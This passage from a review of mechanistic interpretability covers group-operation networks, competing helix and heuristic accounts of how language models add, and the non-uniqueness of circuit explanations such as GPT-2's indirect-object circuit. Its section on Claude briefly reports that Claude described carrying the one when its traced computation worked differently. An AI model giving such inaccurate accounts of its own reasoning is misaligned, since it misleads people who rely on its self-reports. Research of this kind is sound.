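- Swapping the embeddings (the stored numbers) for the two inputs reduced accuracy to 1%. The neurons need different information about each permutation, so this should break them.
- Reversing the signs of both sets of numbers left accuracy at 100%, because they still cancel. Reversing only one set reduced it to 0%.
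- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. With absolute values, negative totals count as well, so each neuron can do the work of two.

Stander and colleagues thought the last result was especially telling, because nothing in the matrix account predicts it.

Most of the evidence that the networks multiply matrices also fits the explanation that they use cosets. For example, 25 of the cosets each contain all the permutations that move an object from one particular place to another. The correct answer and a candidate share one of these cosets for each object they both move to the same place. The number they share equals the trace of the 5 × 5 grid. A network that counts shared cosets could therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, and tests of the scores alone could not distinguish the two.

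### An account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that each team had described a real property of the neurons but missed how the neurons work together. In their account, the network contains a small set of arrows, and the matrices of a representation only rearrange these arrows. With four objects, the arrows can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation of the objects turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. With five objects, there can be five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space.

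Each neuron uses a pair of arrows, and together the neurons cover every pair. Each input permutation's contribution to a neuron depends on where the permutation sends one of that neuron's arrows. Many permutations send an arrow to the same place, and these form a coset. The neurons therefore concentrate on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, and their inputs follow the matrices of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron input with both properties must have this arrow structure.

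The new account also explains a puzzling result in the earlier data. Permutations of five objects have two different representations by 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one of them much more often than the other. Matrix size can't explain the difference, but the number of arrows can. The more common representation needs only five arrows, and so at least 25 neurons to cover all the pairs, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those that need fewer arrows. Explaining this pattern is better evidence for the account than its tidiness is, although Wu and colleagues already knew of the pattern.

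The arrow structure also gives the network a symmetry. A candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct answer, not on which two permutations the network combines. If a network followed the account perfectly, the correct answer would therefore outscore the runner-up by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove how accurate a network is. Trying all 14,400 inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation. But if an explanation captures how the network works, it should provide a shortcut. A compact proof is a guarantee of accuracy that takes less work than trying every input. The method has four steps:

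1. **Idealised model.** A program uses the explanation to build a tidied-up copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. **Margin.** The program works out how far the correct answer's score is above the best wrong answer's in the idealised model. For the arrow account, the symmetry means that it only has to run one pair of inputs.
3. **Error bound.** The program compares the weights of the real and idealised networks, and calculates the most that the differences between them could reduce this lead.
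4. **Guarantee.** For every input where the margin is larger than the error bound, the real network must give the correct answer. The share of such inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the correct answer scores 10 in the idealised model and the best wrong answer scores 6, a margin of 4. If the real network's weights could reduce this margin by at most 3, the correct answer still wins by at least 1. If they could reduce it by 5, the program cannot guarantee a correct answer for that input, though the network may well give one.

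The program checks the idealised model against the real weights, so a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only one with an error bound too large to be useful. An accurate but very complicated explanation also does poorly, because checking it takes as long as trying all the inputs. A simple explanation therefore does well only if it is close to the real network, and the test measures simplicity by the computing time saved, not by a reader's impression.

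### Guaranteed accuracy for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Tested on every input, the networks had an average accuracy of 100%. The coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for all of them. The arrow account's guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that many did not follow the arrow account. In some, the neurons did not cover all the pairs of arrows. In others, a direction that should have been the same for all the neurons varied between them. In the 55% of networks where they found neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Those networks account for practically all of the overall average of 50.4%, so the average for the other 45% must have been close to zero. The 91.7% therefore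 measures how well the explanation works where it seems to apply, not its success rate on networks in general.

The proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. This difference is small, but it would grow with the size of the group. If the number of permutations doubled and the number of neurons stayed the same, trying every input would take about eight times as long, while the proof would take only about four times as long.

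The networks in which the direction varied also tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck before it reached the tidy solution. If so, researchers have some reason to expect a tidy mechanism in a network that trained well. But the untidy networks were not rare, and anyone who tested only accuracy would hardly have noticed the difference.

### What interventions and failed proofs can settle

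Wu and colleagues do not treat the coset account's score of 0% as a refutation. The account had passed all of Stander and colleagues' interventions, and it correctly describes how the neurons respond to their inputs, but it is much vaguer about how the network turns those responses into output scores. The program had to use the worst case for everything the account left unspecified, which made the error bound larger than the margin. A better translation of the informal account into a proof might also have given a better guarantee. So a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high guarantee is strong evidence for it.

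The interventions have the opposite limitation. A failed test would have been strong evidence against the coset account, but passing is only weak evidence for it, because networks with a different mechanism pass too. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the networks cannot use the coset algorithm. The results still went in the same direction. Swapping the embeddings reduced accuracy to about 4%, reversing the signs of one input's numbers reduced it to zero, and using absolute values cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

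The absolute value result has a more general explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. In the arrow account, the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so only the absolute values affect the scores. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes an already correct network more confident. Stander and colleagues were correct that the matrix account had not predicted this, but the result wasn't evidence for cosets in particular.

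McCracken and colleagues think modular addition uses approximate cosets, so they would probably say the networks with modulus 53 use them too. That would make it less surprising that the two kinds of network respond alike. But this view extends the coset account to cases that the original version excludes, and it doesn't make the interventions any better at distinguishing exact cosets from other mechanisms.

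### How the explanations improved

Elegance would not have helped anyone choose among the three accounts of the permutation networks. Chughtai and colleagues' account covers every finite group with one formula, Stander and colleagues' reduces the task to a set of yes/no tests, and Wu and colleagues' has the most symmetry. The first account was incomplete, and the one that improved on it was at least as elegant. Researchers distinguished between them by closely examining the weights and testing how much of each network's accuracy an explanation could account for. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their own understanding when they tried and failed to prove guarantees.

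Elegance was more useful for deciding where to look. All three teams took their ideas from the mathematics of groups, and these ideas led them to real structure in the networks. But researchers chose these tasks because the tasks have complete mathematical descriptions. It is reasonable to expect symmetry in a network that combines permutations, because the task is symmetric, but the message filter's task has no comparable symmetry.

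Stander and colleagues stress that the work was difficult even with a small network, a well-understood task and access to every possible input. They recommend treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly. Wu and colleagues' results show why studying one network is not enough. They trained 100 networks, all of which had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had reported. A researcher who studied only one of the 55 tidy networks could have explained it almost completely without seeing any sign that the same explanation fails for many of the others.

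## How language models add numbers

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and researchers have two very different explanations of how they add. One is an elegant geometric explanation based on the Clock, while the other involves thousands of neurons, most of which apply partial rules. Both come from experiments on GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two openly available models with six to seven billion parameters, and on Meta's Llama 3 family.

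These models take in each number up to several hundred as a single token. They don't receive separate digits, so they can't simply add column by column as schoolchildren do. After "36 + 59 =", the model has to produce the whole answer as its next token.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how models represent numbers. They ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and looked for patterns in the activations. Some patterns repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so the activations for 7, 17 and 27 had something in common. Among the numbers below 100, another pattern grew steadily with the size of the number. A helix combines both traits because it circles as it climbs.

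They modelled the activations for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the other eight are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair gives a position on a dial, as in the Clock, and the dial with period 10 shows the number's last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten, so their own expectations had some influence on the explanation.

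They tested the helix with activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, replaced the activations for that number with those for a, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to a + b. Then they repeated the test with the helix's approximation in place of the real activations. For comparison, they also tested principal component analysis, a generic statistical fit that keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most, without using any assumptions about numbers. The table gives each method's best result at any layer.

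| Task | Real activations | Helix | Generic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered about 86% of the effect of the real activations, compared with about 74% for the generic fit. The formula stopped working when Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting it, so it isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from a number's activations damaged addition about as much as removing all of that number's activations at the same layer.

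On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the generic fit. GPT-J must therefore use some information about numbers that the helix leaves out. The result on the last task is surprising, since the model only has to repeat a.

Other models represent numbers in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families and found that their number representations share the same 63 strongest frequencies. When a model was about to get a calculation wrong, they pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division, depending on the model and layer. These results are strong evidence that waves describe how models represent numbers, but they don't show how models add them.

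### From the helix to the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock, the method that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network:

1. The model represents each number as a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position in the text.
3. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. Those in layers 19 to 27 turn the new helix into scores for the possible answers.

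There is good evidence that the helix for the sum exists. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched it in at the last position, its nine quantities did better at some layers than a generic fit with 27. They suppose that the neurons turn two helices into one by using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, but they couldn't isolate that calculation.

That missing step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, which also produces the right angle. The evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock in particular. In Llama 3.1, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that model probably uses a modified method.

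They do offer a reason why a model might need dials. If it instead placed the numbers along a line and added the distances, small errors of position on a long line would be enough to give the wrong whole number. When they simulated this method with a line that fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, it got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

### A bag of heuristics

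In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B and repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Using activation patching, they found a circuit of the multilayer perceptrons and a few attention heads. To test its faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and measured the correct answer's score relative to the top answer's. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the result with every component averaged and 1 is the result from the full model.

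They then looked inside the later layers, where the answer first appears. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and found that most followed a recognisable heuristic, or partial rule. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. They sorted the rules into five types:

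- **Range:** one of the inputs, or the answer, lies between two values.
- **Remainder:** an input or the answer leaves a particular remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** an input or the answer has certain digits in certain places, such as a final 5.
- **Equal inputs:** the two numbers are the same.
- **Several results:** the answer to a division belongs to a small set, such as 4, 5 and 7.

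For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule. The team also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and found that the heuristics built up gradually. Removing them ruined the model's arithmetic at every stage tested, so the team saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

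### Weak points of the heuristic account

The 91% is less impressive than it sounds. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types after looking at the neurons, allowed many versions of each, and counted a match when a neuron's strongest examples overlapped with the rule's by 60%. Even if a neuron's activity were unrelated to whether the first number was even, about half of its strongest examples would have an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types reflect what people find easy to recognise.

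Interventions give better evidence. When the team ablated all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the questions it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other questions fell less. The model still got about two-thirds of the affected questions right, which Nikankin and colleagues attribute partly to other heuristics that also support each answer. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because backup heuristics could also explain a much smaller drop.

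In a second, stricter test, the team used only the numbers in a question and its correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then ablated neurons belonging to those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics. If the labels had been meaningless, there could easily have been no such difference.

The account explains errors poorly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had more associated heuristic neurons on average, though a model that adds up partial rules would be expected to fail when too few apply. For the wrong answers, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The strengths of the rules therefore matter more than their number, and someone with only the list of rules couldn't predict which sums the model would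 get wrong.

Both teams ran most of their experiments on questions the model had answered correctly. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used numbers below 100. It got only 23% right in the other study, which used numbers up to 300 and prompts without instructions. An explanation of GPT-J's correct answers therefore leaves out much of what it does with larger numbers.

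### Adding 36 and 59 both ways

On the helix account, the model adds 36 and 59 by adding their positions on each dial:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is close to 95 or 195 |

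The climbing part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195. On the heuristic account, one neuron responds to sums that end in 5 and another to sums between 90 and 100. The only sum to which both respond is 95.

A neuron whose activity rises and falls periodically as the sum increases could look like either a digit heuristic or a range heuristic. If its period is 10 and it peaks at 5, it is most active for sums ending in 5, so it would count as a digit heuristic. If its period is 100 and it peaks at 95, it is most active for sums between about 85 and 105. It would look like a range heuristic if researchers tested only sums below 150, but with larger sums it would also become active around 195 and 295.

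Nikankin and colleagues give examples of both kinds of neuron in Llama3-8B. One mainly raises the scores of numbers from 250 to 259, which looks like a true range. Another raises the scores of 63, 163, 263, 363 and 464, which repeat roughly every hundred, as a wave would. The researchers regard the waves as real but only part of a more complex mechanism.

GPT-J's errors also fit more than one explanation. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, 46% of the wrong numbers it gave were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. The dials explain this well. If all four counted equally and each scored candidates as in the Clock, 95 would get 4 points, 85 and 105 would get 3.81, and 94 and 96 would get only 1.12. But a model that combined a correct last digit with a poor estimate of size would make the same mistakes.

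The two explanations also agree that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, later multilayer perceptrons add them, and a small percentage of neurons is enough for most correct answers. They disagree about whether the neurons work together. In the helix account, the neurons jointly build one representation of the sum, which the later layers depend on. Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent rules that each make certain answers more likely.

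A researcher could distinguish these by changing the sum inside the model. To change 95 to 97, they would turn the period-5 dial by 144°, the period-10 dial by 72° and the period-100 dial by 7.2°, and move slightly up the helix. The period-2 dial would stay where it is, since both numbers are odd. If the later layers depend on the shared sum, the model should answer 97, and the same change should add two to any other sum. If many neurons respond to the inputs directly, rules such as "the second number ends in 9" would still favour 95.

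### Two paths in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and the other works out its last digit. According to an MIT article quoted on a web forum, the first path gives roughly 92, while the second uses the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate had been 88, the nearest would have been 85, which is ten too low.

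This two-path explanation is closer to the heuristic account, because neither path can add the numbers alone. But the last-digit path does the same job as the dial with period 10, and two combined paths are much tidier than thousands of separate rules. The tracing relies on transcoders, so Olah's warning about false mechanisms applies to it.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. That method is tidy and would give the right answer, but it doesn't match the paths Anthropic traced.

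Some models do contain information about carrying. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes are simple classifiers that try to extract a fact from a model's activations. By layer 19 of 32, they detected almost perfectly whether a sum involved a carry in the ones, tens or hundreds place. Yan takes the order in which such information appears as evidence of structured computation.

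Finding information about the carry inside a model isn't evidence that the model adds by carrying. A sum has a carry from the ones place exactly when its last digit is smaller than the last digit of either input. For example, if one input ends in 6 and the sum ends in 5, there was a carry. A model that found the answer in some other way would therefore still contain enough information to work out whether there was a carry.

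### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers the question "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same method for days of the week and hours of the day. Language models represent the months in a circle, so starting at August and going halfway round would have been a more direct and elegant method.

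They showed this by patching between tasks. When they took the activations for the answer to "6 + 8 =" and put them into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It did this about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. Patching from a month question into a sum made it answer 14 or sometimes 114, as expected if its longest dial has a period of 100. The model sometimes computed the correct sum but still gave the wrong answer. For "twenty months after October", its activations often encoded 30, but it failed to convert 30 to the right month.

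Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that layer's multilayer perceptron reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron's output is like an arrow, and the sum of the arrows points to the correct position on the dial. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, an informal account from an interpretability company, describes a separate small addition on each dial. For 6 + 8, the dial with period 5 adds 1 and 3 to get 4, while the dial with period 10 adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which is at position 4 on that dial.

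These results favour the helix account, at least for this model, because the neurons in a group produce the answer jointly. They also supply part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. The formulas behind the Clock require multiplying a signal from one input by a signal from the other. Neurons in Llama multiply two signals, and for months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one signal from each input. In ordinary addition, however, both signals already depended on both inputs, so the calculation is less clear.

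Feucht and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one proposed above. For "four months after March", they set the dials to 6 instead of 7, which should change the answer from July to June. Such changes moved the answers to the intended values across all their tasks, even though the team had found the dials using only ordinary sums. But they had to make the dials ten times their normal size. They suggest that the dials alone may not fully override what happens later in the model, so other signals, perhaps including independent heuristics, may still contribute to the answer.

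The study also shows how an elegant pattern can mislead. The model adds months using dials suited to base ten, then needs an extra step to convert the result back to a month. But it also represents the months in a circle, so anyone who knew about the Clock might reasonably have guessed that it adds months by rotating around that circle. Feucht and colleagues have not explained how the extra step works, and they studied only one model.

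### Comparing centimetres with metres

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m also has a neat solution, which is to convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested the idea that models do this against several other explanations, using seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The models did well when one quantity was much larger and made many more mistakes when the two were close.

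Sasaki and colleagues turned each candidate explanation into a simple statistical model and used it to predict how strongly the language model would prefer one answer to the other on new questions. The scores below are for metric lengths and the smallest Qwen3 model. A score of 1 means the explanation predicted all the variation in the language model's preferences. In close comparisons, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

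| Explanation | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the true lengths | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| A long list of heuristics | 0.886 | 0.687 |

If Sasaki and colleagues had scored only the full set of comparisons, the neat explanation would have seemed fairly good, with a score of 0.692. Close comparisons distinguish the candidate explanations much better because the cues conflict there. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger number favours the first length, but the larger unit favours the second, which is longer.

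Interventions gave the same ranking. The model's answers changed as predicted more often when Sasaki and colleagues altered its internal signals for the difference in numbers and the difference in units than when they altered its signals for the two converted lengths. They caution that their tests don't identify a unique mechanism or rule out every alternative.

This evidence favours heuristics, though for a different task and different models. It doesn't favour messier explanations as such, because the two crude cues are about as simple as the conversion, and on close comparisons they predicted the model's behaviour better than the long list did. Converting units is the right way to do the task, but that gave little reason to think the model did it.

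### Adding longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) ask in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* whether models that add well have learned a general rule. They borrow "quus", the philosopher Saul Kripke's arithmetical counterpart to "grue". Quus gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so sums of smaller numbers can't show which of the two operations someone has learned.

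Barman and colleagues trained several small language models on sums and then tested them on longer numbers. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94% of new sums of that size right, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% with one or two more digits. Lucie-7B was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 14%.

The researchers then gave the models extra information about numbers, encoded as waves like those in the helix. A probe could now identify the last digit of the sum from Llama's activations 85% of the time, up from 13%. Addition accuracy with one or two extra digits rose to 27%, but with three or four it was still only 0.1%. A good representation of numbers was therefore not enough to let the model add numbers of every length.

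Giving a model the rule didn't solve the problem either. Barman and colleagues described a step-by-step method to the larger model Qwen3-32B and asked it to write out every step. It got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct sequence of steps.

Barman and colleagues consider their results consistent with both the waves and the heuristics. A bag of heuristics would probably fail on unfamiliar lengths, because its rules cover particular ranges and patterns. The helix is also compatible with such failures. It describes numbers that fit in a single token, and dials with periods of up to 100 can't determine every digit of a 16-digit answer, so a model that used them for short sums would need another method for long ones. The helix may therefore still explain two-digit sums, but the failures are a reason not to conclude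 from it that a model has learned addition in general.

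## When several explanations of a language model pass the same tests

The helix and the heuristics predict different results when someone changes the sum inside a model, so researchers could test one against the other. Often, though, every explanation passes the usual tests. When incompatible explanations fit the same evidence, the problem is called underdetermination. Elegance is an obvious way to choose among them, but how well it works depends on how many explanations pass and whether the elegant ones are more likely to be right.

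### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Statisticians call a question identifiable if the evidence can single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether questions about mechanisms are identifiable, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs and two layers of three neurons. It computed "exclusive or", answering yes when exactly one input was on.

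Many researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Following this method, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "A or B", that matched its activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

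Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for exclusive or checks that at least one input is on and that the two inputs are not both on. Another checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", then combines the results. Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that matched the steps of each algorithm, then used activation patching to check whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

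Many of the 45,000 explanations may differ only in the label of a neuron or two, so the problem is probably smaller than that number implies. But the two algorithms are different procedures, and both passed a test that used interventions.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each layer of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. Language models learn many tasks, which might similarly reduce how many explanations they have. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

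Having several explanations isn't always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an explanation depends on a chosen level of detail, so nobody should expect only one. A coarse explanation and a fine one can both be true. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found do conflict, because they have the same level of detail but either describe different steps or place the same steps in different neurons.

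### When the smallest circuit is wrong

One reply that Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept several explanations, provided each lets people predict or control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for an engineer who only needs to predict what the network will do, but it doesn't help someone who has to know whether the message filter contains a second mechanism.

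Another reply is to choose the circuit with the fewest parts, but in these experiments that still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that researchers should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more neuron. They see more promise in checking each explanation against several kinds of evidence and in stricter causal tests, which would require researchers to justify leaving parts out of an explanation.

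*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of how choosing the smallest circuit can lead to the wrong answer. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A or only B gives the right output for both inputs. Someone who prefers fewer parts would reject the circuit that contains both neurons, and would then have no way to choose between A and B, because they play identical roles.

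Interventions settle the matter. The researcher gives the network an input of 0 and sets one neuron to 1:

| | Ordinary inputs | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with A only | Correct | Predicts 1 | Predicts 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Correct | Predicts 0 | Predicts 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Correct | Predicts 1 | Predicts 1 |
| Actual network | – | Outputs 1 | Outputs 1 |

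Only the largest circuit gets everything right. A researcher would have been right to say that A is enough, but wrong to add that the network doesn't use B. Sober associates that mistake with the razor of denial.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this situation from one where researchers allow explanations so flexible that many fit by luck. Limiting the complexity of explanations makes lucky fits less likely, for the same reason that it helps against overfitting. If a network instead has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, researchers need to run more varied interventions. The right interventions were obvious in the example, but they are hard to find in a large model.

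### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that it does so about 80% of the time.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this behaviour with 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. Wang and colleagues tested whether this circuit was faithful, complete and free of unnecessary parts, and acknowledged that the tests revealed gaps.

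Their measure of faithfulness compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name:

faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's score for Mary − its score for John) / (full model's score for Mary − its score for John)

The circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

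- Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections, but tested it by ablating whole components. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores.
- They replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over sentences containing three different names. Using activations from a single such sentence gave lower scores.
- They allowed each head to work only at particular positions in the text, and ablated it everywhere else. Ablating the components outside the circuit at every position, without distinguishing positions, gave lower scores.

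Testing individual connections at particular positions matches the original explanation best, and it gave a median score well over 100%. A circuit that scores above 100% gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so parts outside the circuit must be reducing that advantage. Leaving those parts out makes the explanation neater but incomplete.

The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points in one sentence and 0.5 in another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1. Averaging the points first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the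 model much better on average than on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because other researchers had built it directly from a program. It calculates what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing the connection's activations with zeros destroys that information and makes the connection seem necessary, but replacing them with activations from another text changes nothing and makes it seem irrelevant.

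Both results are correct because the two tests measure different things. In GPT-2, ablating with zeros tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including whatever makes it predict that a name comes next. Ablating with averages leaves that part working and tests only how the model chooses between the names. A researcher who prefers the smaller circuit might therefore be choosing the answer to a narrower question without realising it.

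### Alternative circuits in newer models

Researchers have since found alternative circuits in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) finds circuits that overlap little but are all faithful to the same task, and proves that such circuits can exist. A large model has so many combinations of connections that some will add up to nearly the same result. Small differences between these results don't change the model's answer as long as that answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

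It is less clear how much these differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the input data for the same task produces different but interchangeable circuits. If so, choosing the neatest one does little harm. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that varying seven choices in the analysis produces circuits that are not interchangeable. Researchers would therefore have to check whether two circuits are interchangeable before using elegance to choose between them.

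How much a circuit varies between inputs and tasks also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components change little from one input to another, but they also look alike for unrelated tasks because they mostly contain the same multilayer perceptrons. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but also from input to input. A short list of components may therefore look like a neat explanation of one task when it would do almost as well for another.

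Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every combination of 12 neurons in three small language models. Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the activations from a question that asked only about the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) to the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

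Those 12 neurons seem to carry the model from Simba to Scar in the experiment. There are only 4,096 ways to choose some of the 12, so Yavuz could try them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. That happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the correct answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. If it holds, unique explanations may be easier to find for answers that a model strongly prefers.

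### Simplified models that diverge on new data

Sometimes researchers study a simplified copy of a model instead of selecting a circuit from it. They might keep only the few directions in which the model's activations vary most, or sort the activations into clusters. If the copy gives the same outputs, they usually assume that it works in much the same way as the model.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested that assumption with transformers trained on matching brackets and on completing code. They set aside test data that differed systematically from the training data. Simplified copies of the models matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on the new data. In some cases the copy failed on new data that the original handled correctly.

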